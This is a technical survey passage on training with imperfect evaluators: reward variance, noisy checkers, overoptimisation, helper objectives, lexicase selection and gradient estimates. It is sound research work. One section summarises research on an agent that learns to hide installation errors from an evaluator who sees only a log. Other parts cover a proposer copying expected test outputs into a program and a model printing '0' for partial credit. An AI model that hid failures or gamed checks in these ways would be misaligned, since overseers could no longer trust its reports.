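In another version of the task, with k = 5, the agent saw an extra symbol at every step. With probability β the symbol identified the current remainder, and otherwise it was random. An auxiliary loss trained the network to predict this symbol before seeing it. The loss didn't help when β was 0, because the symbol was always random, but when β was 0.1 the agent reached 0.93 of the best possible success rate.

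Most of that success came from seeing the symbols, since an agent that saw them but had no auxiliary loss reached 0.90. The loss helped more on numbers longer than those in training, raising the score from 0.61 to 0.80.

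## Imperfect evaluators: accuracy, noise and spread of scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then train a policy on its scores. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks in the right order. But a policy gradient update also depends on how far apart the scores are, so a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy.

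### Two scorers and three outputs

Suppose a policy picks each of three outputs with probability 1/3, and their true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0. Scorer A gives them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the right order. Scorer B gives them 0.8, 1.0 and 0, which swaps the best two.

If each output has its own parameter, a small policy gradient step changes the average true reward in proportion to

Σ (true reward − mean true reward) · (score − mean score)

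For A, the sum is 0.467 × 0.01 + 0.067 × 0 + 0.533 × 0.01 = 0.01. For B, it is 0.467 × 0.2 + 0.067 × 0.4 + 0.533 × 0.6 = 0.44. B, the scorer that makes a mistake, therefore raises the true reward 44 times as fast at the first step.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| First-step gain | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| First-step gain, scores divided by their standard deviation | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| True reward after unlimited training | 1 | 0.6 |

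Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, puts A ahead of B, because it removes A's only disadvantage. B also does worse in the long run. B gives the second-best output its highest score, so the average true reward rises from 0.53 to about 0.66 and then falls back towards 0.6.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of the first result. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the outputs a policy is likely to produce. However accurate the reward model, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

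(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times as long. When likely outputs have nearly equal scores, the gradient is small and can grow only slowly.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates excellent answers from good ones may give almost the same score to every answer a weak policy produces, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another. Reward variance does not matter in best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because the choice depends only on how the answers are ranked. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

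### Training with a perfect ranking

To test the theory, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of true rewards. They trained five other reward models to imitate its preferences, using different mixtures of training pairs. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's own scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking but nearly erases the differences on those prompts. A 2.8-billion-parameter language model then trained on each of them with RLOO. These are four of the rewards:

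| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Imitation trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, one of the imitations worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imitations and sometimes fell.

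After half a pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But each correlation is based on only six reward models, and in four similar experiments with a smaller language model, the correlation with variance was between 0.26 and 0.41.

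How the researchers normalised the scores also matters. They divided each reward model's scores by a single standard deviation, calculated over 5,000 outputs for 500 prompts. This puts the reward models on a common scale but doesn't restore the spread of scores on prompts where it was compressed. GRPO divides separately for each prompt, which would cancel the factor of 0.001, so the most striking comparison might disappear there.

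They repeated a different experiment with GRPO, using four public reward models. For one language model, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain in true reward (0.131, against 0.067 to 0.101 for the others). For the other two language models, the four reward models produced similar gains.

### When rescaling amplifies noise

In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the scores by a large number, which should offset the smaller steps caused by low variance, didn't change the pattern. Their explanation is that when the variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores multiplies the noise as well.

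Errors in the scores cause a similar problem. Suppose every score in the three-output example has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Scorer A then rates the worst output above the best one about 39% of the time, and dividing by the scores' standard deviation makes the resulting advantages as large as those from a correct ranking. Scorer B almost never reverses the two outputs, because its scores for them are 0.8 apart.

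An appendix to *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimated update. Other things being equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a learned model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that the division acts as a step size that adapts to each prompt, so it can still be useful, though it is safest when small differences in score reflect real differences in quality.

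### Errors that help

A wrong score can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, start from the rate at which policy gradient changes an output's parameter in a simple policy:

probability of the output × (its score − the average score)

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best output's parameter grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, while the mediocre output's parameter grows at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. Even though every score is correct, the policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time. The best output is then so rare that the policy can take arbitrarily long to shift towards it.

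If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best output's parameter now grows at 0.020 while the mediocre one's shrinks, so the policy goes straight to the best output. Shang and colleagues sort errors by effects like these:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Harmless, unless the output is the best one |
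| Wrong score for an output the policy almost never produces | Harmless |
| Low score for a mediocre output that is likelier than the best one | Can speed up learning |
| Middling score for a bad output that is likelier than the best one | Can stall learning |
| Top score for a bad output | Can make the policy settle on it |

The proofs cover a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple kind of policy. The paper also tests the fourth row on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. There were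 exceptions, including cases where one constraint was much easier and only partial credit worked. The model that learned to print "0" in Lua for a reward of 0.2 may have stalled in the same way.

The researchers also devised a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking mistake if the worse output still scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models, it usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it isn't a reliable way to choose a reward model.

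### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already suggested that a reward model can be too accurate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of the language model T5 to write long answers to factual questions, using many reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best results.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The most accurate reward models were right only 69% to 77% of the time, so the experiment doesn't cover highly accurate ones. The results were scored by other reward models, which were right only 70% to 78% of the time. Also, because there are more moderately accurate reward models, picking the best of many noisy results will often select one of them by chance.

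Reward variance explains part of the pattern. The best-performing reward model's scores varied more than those of the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, as the theory predicts, but less on factuality. Chen and colleagues list the use of one dataset and one type of reward model as limitations.

### Random mistakes and repeated ones

For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a checker's errors in one number:

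J = (share of correct answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference between the two rates, J, is 0.6. A correct answer then receives 0.6 more reward than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect checker. While J is positive, noise mainly slows learning. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average and training makes the policy worse.

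An average like this can hide a repeated mistake. If the checker always accepts one particular wrong answer, the policy can learn to give that answer even though J is high. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between wrong entries in an answer key. A wrong entry can earn the model a reward every time the model produces it, but it can't be reinforced if the model never does.

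*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests the more dangerous kind of error by replacing correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Corrupting up to 30% of the key did little harm in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models tolerated 70% corruption in maths and science, but at 50% they got worse on graph problems, as Llama did.

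*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports clear damage from noisy data on three benchmarks. Five newer algorithms did no better than GRPO on the same noisy data, and with 50% noise none beat it when the model had several attempts. On AIME, accuracy showed signs of collapse after 400 updates, while the model trained on clean data kept improving. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since the first paper also found damage at 50% noise in some settings.

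### Optimising a proxy too far

Scorer B's rise and fall is a small case of over-optimisation, in which training on a proxy first improves performance on the real goal and then worsens it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers.

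They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, and the whole gain is gone at d = 5. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it.

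Larger proxies and more data raised the peak true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, limiting the damage without improving the true reward at any given KL distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Simple noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then

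expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

When the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half as much as the proxy and never falls. It would fall only with a different kind of noise, or with errors that get worse as the policy moves away from familiar outputs.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

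Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M and the permitted KL divergence K. It grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Optimising beyond that limit risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data also has steeply diminishing returns, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

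In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true rewards and much smaller models served as proxies, the results fitted this curve well, even after random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished answers and did not train a policy on the proxies.

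### Choosing which states to label

Feedback can also be accurate but missing from most of the record. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study which states a designer should label with rewards when the budget covers only some of them. Their learner has a fixed set of recorded steps without rewards. It receives the true reward for the chosen states, fills in zero or the lowest possible reward elsewhere, and learns Q-values from the completed data.

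They compared three simple rules. The first favours states that appear often in the record, and the second picks at random. The third, called guided selection, starts like the first and gradually shifts to states that lead to the most valuable state found so far. These are the average returns with half of the states labelled:

| Task | Frequent states | Guided | Random | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
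| Graph | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Two rooms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Cliff walk | −166 | −133 | −1,236 | −75 |

Random choice did best in the two-room task because the agent has to pass through a bottleneck between the rooms that rarely appears in the record. It did terribly in the cliff task, so no rule is safe in every task.

A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the state that most improves the resulting policy, came close to the best possible choice. Picking 25 of 50 states this way takes at most 1,250 trials, compared with about 10^14 for checking every combination. But each trial requires measuring the resulting policy's return, and avoiding that kind of work may be the reason for labelling so few states.

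The best selections all included states along the best route, nearby states from which the agent could get back to it, and traps. If the learner fills gaps with zeros, an unlabelled trap looks as harmless as an ordinary empty cell.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Human evaluators may see only part of what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a person judges it from a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a second package, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

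Suppose an installation succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 1, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 and skipping the package 0. Installing openly is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and hiding errors is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. But if the evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a silent log conceals a failure, the evaluator values silence at −2p. Hiding errors then earns an average score of

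0.6 + 0.4 × (−2p) = 0.6 − 0.8p

This is more than 0.2 whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.2, the agent scores 0.44 for hiding errors and 0.2 for being open about them, so training favours hiding them. Perfectly consistent judgements and unlimited data wouldn't help, because the evaluator scores the log, not the installation.

The opposite failure occurs when the evaluator is too suspicious. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a sceptical evaluator may assume that the agent skipped it, so the agent learns to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, any policy that looks best to the evaluator but is not best for the true goal must show at least one of these failures.

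It may help to model what the evaluator could see and believe when inferring the true reward from their choices. In simulations of the two installation tasks, this led to the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. The researchers attribute one of the three to luck, because the feedback still fitted several goals. In the fourth case, the agent went on hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the learner cannot work out from any number of comparisons how the evaluator values each of these outcomes. The method also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, although the researchers prove that small mistakes about them cause only small errors when the feedback fits a single goal.

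## Extra objectives and gradients in optimisation

When each candidate has two scores, a search that keeps a population of candidates can compare them on each score separately instead of adding the scores together. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A program that passes eight tests in two seconds dominates one that passes seven in three seconds. If the second program takes only one second, neither dominates the other, so they are incomparable and the search keeps both. A candidate is Pareto optimal if no possible candidate dominates it.

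Adding running time as an objective can help even when the designer cares only about the tests. Running time is then a helper objective, used only to guide the search. It can keep a program that passes fewer tests in the search long enough to lead out of a local optimum, and it can break ties between programs that pass the same number of tests. Either effect can also slow the search down.

### One helper speeds up the search and another ruins it

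*Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?* (Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues, 2007) proved that the same problem can become much easier with one extra objective and much harder with another. The candidates are strings of n bits, and the goal is the string of all ones. Strings made of some ones followed by some zeros, such as 1100, form a path to the goal. Every string on the path scores n + 1, and the goal scores n + 2. Any other string scores its number of zeros.

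The basic search flips each bit with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well. The score first leads it towards all zeros, so it usually joins the path far from the goal. It then wanders back and forth, because all strings on the path have the same score. A random walk needs about n² moves to cover the path, and each move takes about n attempts:

| Helper objective | Strings the search has to try |
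|---|---|
| None | About n³ |
| Number of ones | At most about n² log n |
| Number of zeros | Exponentially many in n |

When the helper is the number of ones, each string on the path dominates those behind it, so the search moves steadily forward. For n = 100, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of attempts from a million to about 46,000. When the helper is the number of zeros, the search moves backwards along the path and can then reach the goal only by flipping at least a third of the bits at once.

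A helper's value here depends on how it ranks the few strings that tie on the main score. Overall agreement with the main score is a poor guide, because the harmful helper ranks all the strings off the path exactly as the main score does, while the useful helper ranks them in the opposite order.

Adding a second objective can help even when it is also hard to optimise alone. Brockhoff and colleagues paired the function with its mirror image, in which zeros and ones swap roles. Each function alone takes about n³ attempts, but a search on both finds both goals in at most about n² log n, because each function provides a direction along the other's path. In a 2009 follow-up, Brockhoff, Friedrich and colleagues reported experiments in which added objectives had similar effects on problems that already had more than one objective.

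Pairing two objectives can also slow a search down. *Plateaus can be harder in multi-objective optimization* (Friedrich, Hebbinghaus and Neumann, 2007) found that a search on several objectives can take exponential time where the corresponding single-objective problems are much easier. *Theoretical Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Multi-Modal Objectives* (Doerr and Zheng, 2021) explains one cause. New candidates descended from other parts of the population can keep replacing the one on a plateau, which restarts its random walk.

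### Splitting a score instead of adding one

In 2001, Joshua Knowles, Richard Watson and David Corne proposed splitting the original score into parts and treating each part as an objective. They called this multi-objectivisation, a term that now also covers adding helper objectives to the original one.

Suppose a search can change program A into B, and B into C, but can't get from A to C directly. The tests fall into two groups, small inputs and large inputs:

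| Program | Small inputs passed | Large inputs passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 9 |

A search that uses the total rejects B and never finds C. When the two groups are separate objectives, A and B are incomparable, so the search can keep B and go on to C.

Julia Handl and colleagues showed in 2008 that splitting a sum into separate objectives can only make candidates incomparable. If one candidate is at least as good on both parts and better on one, its total must be higher, so splitting never reverses a ranking. It can't break a tie either, because two candidates with equal totals have identical parts or a trade-off between them. An added helper can break ties, which explains both the large gain and the large loss on the plateau function. Splitting can still hurt the search by removing a ranking that may have been leading it towards the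 best solution. Handl and colleagues gave examples where splitting turned an exponential running time into a polynomial one, and others where it did the reverse.

The more objectives there are, the less often one candidate dominates another. If two candidates have independent random scores on m objectives, the probability that either dominates is 2^(1−m). This is 50% for two objectives and 0.2% for ten. With ten, the search has almost no basis for discarding candidates, so it keeps exploring ones that are good at something irrelevant.

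Chen and Li (2021), in *Multi-Objectivizing Software Configuration Tuning for a Single Performance Concern*, met this problem when tuning software for a single measure, such as latency (the delay before a response). Simply adding a second measure, such as throughput, generally did worse than the best single-objective method, because the search kept configurations with excellent throughput and terrible latency. Their alternative uses throughput only to keep different configurations apart. In its simplest form, the search minimises two quantities:

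latency + w · throughput and latency − w · throughput

The throughput terms have opposite effects, so neither high nor low throughput is an advantage in itself. One configuration dominates another only if its latency is lower by at least w times the difference in throughput. If w is 0.5 and the latencies are 30 and 35, the slower configuration avoids being dominated only if the throughputs differ by more than 10. Across eight real software systems, this method beat the best of four single-objective methods in most cases, by up to 42%. In the best case, it matched that method's result with 24% as many measurements.

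### Helpers unrelated to the goal

A helper objective can also be useful when it contains no information about the goal. *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (Tanaka, Takadama and Sato, 2026) studies random problems whose local optima form groups called funnels. Within a funnel, small jumps from one local optimum to another all lead to the same final solution, so a search that enters the wrong funnel usually stays there.

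The helper is a random function with a single peak and no connection to the real score. The search starts at that peak and repeatedly moves to the neighbour with the best real score, skipping strings it has already visited and neighbours that the current string dominates. It can therefore accept a lower real score if the helper's score rises. In all but the easiest problems, a chain of such strings linked the helper's peak to the true optimum more than 85% of the time.

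On all but the easiest problems, the method found the optimum more often than iterated local search, which alternates random jumps with climbing. On the hardest, it succeeded about 30% of the time. The strings had only 18 bits, and each run could test up to 32,400 of the 262,144 possible strings, so the results may not carry over to larger problems. The method also never revisits a string, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of this rule from that of the helper.

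Helper objectives can also guarantee a minimum solution quality. *A Theoretical Assessment of Solution Quality in Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Mitavskiy and Zhou, 2014) studies the problem of packing a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Suppose the bag holds 100 kilograms, one item weighs 100 kilograms and is worth 10, and a hundred others weigh 1 kilogram and are worth 1 each. A search that starts with the heavy item must replace it with at least ten light ones in a single change, or the value falls. If the search repairs an overfull bag by removing the least valuable items, it returns to the heavy item. The paper proves that such searches can get stuck at an arbitrarily small fraction of the best value. With helper objectives, including one that favours packings with a high average item value, the search can reach at least half of the best value in a reasonable time.

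An algorithm can try to learn which auxiliary objective is useful when nobody knows in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Selection of Auxiliary Objectives* (Petrova and Buzdalova, 2017) uses a Q-learning agent that picks one objective at each step and receives the change in the main score as its reward. Earlier versions of the method could follow an auxiliary objective that had become harmful and lose the best solution so far. The new version rejects any candidate that lowers the main score, whichever objective the agent picked.

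On one test problem with two helper objectives, the safer version took exactly 1.5 times as long as a search with no helpers. It wasted a third of its steps because one of the three objectives was always harmful and the agent never learned which. A variant that also learned from rejected candidates beat the search without helpers on two of the test problems. On a third problem, where the helpers were of no use, it learned to ignore them.

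### Lexicase selection

A search for programs may use a hundred tests, far too many to treat as separate objectives under Pareto dominance. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, uses the individual results without adding them up. To choose a parent for the next generation, it puts the tests in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first test. It then keeps the best of these on the second test, and so on until one program is left or the tests run out. If several programs are left, it picks one at random.

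Suppose there are four tests and three programs:

| Program | Tests passed | Total | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 75% |
| B | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0% |
| C | 4 | 1 | 25% |

C has the lowest total, but it wins whenever test 4 comes first. B never wins, because A passes every test that B passes and more. In general, lexicase selection never picks a program that another program in the population dominates, and it always selects a program, however many tests there are.

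This protects programs that solve the hard part of a problem but fail the easy parts. In the earlier grid problem, a program that passed only the tests with very large grids would have a low pass rate, but lexicase selection would choose it whenever one of those tests came first.

In 2015, Helmuth and Spector published a benchmark of 29 introductory programming exercises. Their evolutionary system solved 22 of them at least once with lexicase selection, and did better than with selection based on total error. They later found that it solved problems more often still when it ran each program on a random subset of the tests. The signal was noisier, but it helped because the system could use the time saved to evaluate more candidates.

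Lexicase selection works less well when the results are precise numbers. One program usually has the smallest error on the first test, even if only slightly, so the other tests have no influence. A common remedy is to keep every program whose error is close to the best. The method also doesn't distinguish useful specialists from programs that pass a test without solving the problem. For example, a program that always prints "0" becomes a parent whenever the first test has the answer 0 and no other program gets it right.

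### When exact derivatives point the wrong way

A derivative measures how a score would change if a parameter changed slightly. A differentiable physics simulator can produce a derivative for every parameter from one simulated attempt, whereas a reward is only one number. However, these derivatives can point in the wrong direction even when they are exact.

Take the score

f(x) = (1 if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0) − 0.1x

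and suppose a learner chooses θ and then acts at x = θ + ε, where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At θ = −1, there are two ways to estimate how the average score changes with θ:

- first-order: the average of f′(θ + ε)
- value-only: the average of [f(θ + ε) − f(θ)] · ε

The derivative of f is −0.1 everywhere except at the jump, which a random sample almost never hits exactly, so the first-order estimate is −0.1. But raising θ also makes x more likely to land beyond the jump. This adds 0.242, the height of the normal curve one standard deviation from its centre, to the slope of the average score. The true slope is therefore 0.242 − 0.1 = 0.142.

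The value-only estimate is correct on average, although 84% of samples have the wrong sign. These samples stay below the jump and average −0.07. The 16% that cross it average +1.27, which makes the overall average positive. A batch of ten contains no crossing 18% of the time, and its estimate then has the wrong sign. Larger batches fix this, but they can't fix the first-order estimate, because every sample gives −0.1.

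If θ must stay between −5 and 5, the first-order estimate leads the learner from −1 to −5, where the average score is 0.5. The true slope leads it to about 1.66, where the average score is 0.79. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives a similar example with −0.5θ² in place of −0.1x. In that example, first-order estimates stop the learner at θ = 0, but the best value of θ is about 0.37.

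### Mixing the two estimates

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) shows that contact and friction produce such jumps in robot simulations. A ball that just clears a wall lands far beyond it, while one thrown slightly lower hits the wall and stops.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp doesn't solve the problem. If the ramp in the example is 0.001 wide, its slope is 1,000, and the first-order estimate is right on average. But only about one sample in 4,000 lands on the ramp. A batch of 1,000 misses it 79% of the time, and then every sample gives −0.1, so the estimate looks reliable. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

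Their remedy mixes the two estimates:

α · first-order + (1 − α) · value-only

The usual choice of α gives more weight to the estimate that varies less between samples. In the example, this would put all the weight on the wrong estimate. Suh and colleagues therefore reduce α when the two estimates disagree by more than a set tolerance. If the first-order estimate may shift the result by at most 0.05, α can't exceed 0.05/0.242, or about 0.21. At that limit, the mixture is about 0.09, which has the right sign.

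In the simulations, the better estimate depended on the physics. When one block pushed another through a soft spring, first-order estimates led to faster learning. When the spring was 100 times as stiff, value-only estimates worked better. The mixture matched the better method in both cases. In a tennis task, a paddle trained with first-order estimates missed many of the balls. A paddle trained with the mixture learned to return them, but only slightly faster than one trained with value-only estimates.

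In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and found that the tolerance needed a different setting for each task, ranging from 0.005 to 100 million. They propose testing for scores that vary a lot while their derivatives hardly vary, as in the step example. When this pattern appears, their method uses only the value-only estimate. One setting of this test worked for all the tasks with jumps.

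On three standard simulated robot tasks, however, checking for jumps did not improve results. Weighting the two estimates by their variance, separately for each time step and action, worked best or tied for best. Even with much stiffer contacts than usual, noisy derivatives were a bigger problem than biased ones.

### Derivatives that explode

Noise in first-order estimates often comes from chaos, the tendency of small differences to grow. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain that the derivative of a long simulation is a product of one term per step. If each step magnifies a small change by 10%, the change is about 190 million times as large after 200 steps. In a simulated four-legged robot, the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, even though the average score varied smoothly with the policy's parameters.

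Value-only estimates avoid this because they depend on the scores, not on how steeply the scores change. Suh and colleagues prove that the variance of these estimates grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the number of action dimensions, if the scores stay within a fixed range. In *PIPPS* (2019), a modest change in a policy's parameters multiplied the variance of the first-order estimate by about 400,000, so an accurate estimate would then have required about 400 million samples.

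Chaos may affect only part of a problem. Metz and colleagues describe a simulation that packs discs of two sizes into a box. Derivatives are useful when the discs start close to a stable arrangement, because small changes then lead to the same packing. From a random start, small changes lead to very different packings, and the variance of the derivatives grows rapidly as the simulation gets longer.

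### Removing a few bad samples

Two recent papers on humanoid robots suggest that exact derivatives can be very useful once the effect of a few extreme samples is limited. In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) trained a simulated robot to copy recorded human movements. They compared the simulator's exact gradients with those of a neural network trained to imitate the simulator. Along the same movements, the two agreed closely on most samples and differed mainly on those with the largest gradients, where exact derivatives can grow without limit as contacts form or break.

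*∇PO* (2026) reports that in one batch of 131,072 samples, a single sample's gradient was about two billion times the median. The usual safeguard shrinks all the gradients in a batch until their total size is acceptable, which reduces the normal ones to almost nothing. The new method shrinks only gradients more than three times the median. Without this limit, every training run collapsed. The method took 1.5 minutes to match the score that PPO, which uses value-only estimates, first reached five hours into a six-hour run.

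The limit on individual samples also helped the learned imitation. After 4,000 updates, the score was 0.883 with exact gradients and 0.869 with the imitation's gradients. Without the limit, and with shorter simulated sequences, the imitation reached only 0.828. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require exact gradients.

This remedy works only if the extreme gradients are uninformative. In the ramp example, the rare gradient of 1,000 is the only evidence that moving right is better. Cutting it to three times the median would leave an estimate close to −0.1, which has the wrong sign, and a larger batch would not correct it. Lu and Chen found that the extreme samples in their task carried no useful signal. They also note that copying movements suits exact gradients, because the reward is dense and points towards the recorded movement almost everywhere.

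Derivatives also give no guidance where they are zero. A robot's hand that hasn't yet touched a box has no effect on it, so the exact gradient doesn't show that the hand should move closer. *∇PO* adds an artificial pull towards the box to the gradient calculation, without changing the simulated motion or the reward. Like a shaping reward, the pull guides the robot towards useful contact, but it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

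## Written diagnostics for language models that search

A search over prompts or programs has no derivatives to follow, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. But a language model can read an error message and work out which line to change. An evaluator runs each candidate, and the model writes the next one from a prompt that includes the results.

### What feedback can change

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, compare this loop with older methods for optimising a function whose formula is unknown. An older method picks its next candidate x by

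x_(k+1) = q(θ_k)

where θ_k is a small model of the problem that the method refits after every result. A language model picks it by

x_(k+1) = q(θ, c_k)

where θ stands for the model's fixed parameters and c_k for the text in its prompt, including earlier candidates and the feedback on them. New feedback changes c_k but not θ. It therefore changes what the model reads but not how the model interprets it, which depends on the model's training.

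A misleading message wastes attempts but doesn't make a worse candidate win, because the search still selects candidates by score. However, written feedback can make a weak score easier to exploit. For example, if the feedback includes the expected outputs of failed tests, the proposer can copy them into the program.

Language models tend to stay close to the best candidate so far when they see only scores. Redko and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts each to minimise functions whose formulas they couldn't see, and compared them with CMA-ES, a standard method that samples points around a moving centre and adapts how widely it samples. On functions with many low points, the language models beat CMA-ES in 82% of comparisons. On problems based on physical systems, where good solutions were isolated, they won only 40% and explored about 22% of the search area, compared with 71% for CMA-ES.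 Even when the researchers asked the models to act as Bayesian optimisers, which deliberately try uncertain regions, their next proposal was close to the best point already found.

### Experiments that favour fuller feedback

Diagnostics might help a proposer escape this pattern by showing why a candidate failed. GEPA, a prompt optimiser published in 2025, is built on this idea. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how GEPA chooses among prompts. It records each prompt's score on every training example and sets aside any prompt that another one dominates. It then picks one of the rest with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which it scores highest. A prompt that is best on six examples is three times as likely to be picked as one that is best on two.

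GEPA runs the chosen prompt on two or three examples. The proposer reads the scores and diagnostics, suggests what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those examples, GEPA evaluates it in full and adds it to the pool. Like lexicase selection, GEPA keeps specialist prompts that selection by average score would eliminate.

The GEPA paper reports that its method can match or beat GRPO with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of written feedback, because GRPO trains the model's parameters while GEPA only rewrites the prompt.

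Other systems give the proposer different extra information. In Feedback Descent, also from 2025, an evaluator compares each new candidate with the best one so far and explains which is better and why. The proposer reads these explanations before its next attempt. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, which searches for programs, recommends scoring each program in several ways even when only one score matters. Programs that do well on different scores tend to be built differently, so they give the proposer more varied examples to work from.

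Agrawal and colleagues tested the value of extra information more directly by running their own system with and without it. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square, and another was to write faster kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor:

| Task | Measure | Score only | With extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for analysing support requests | Test score | 82.5 | 86.3 |
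| Circle packing | Share of the best score | 94% | 100% |
| Kernels, optimised separately | At least 10% faster than the standard version | 12.9% | 32.3% |
| Kernels, optimised together | At least 10% faster than the standard version | 0% | 40% |

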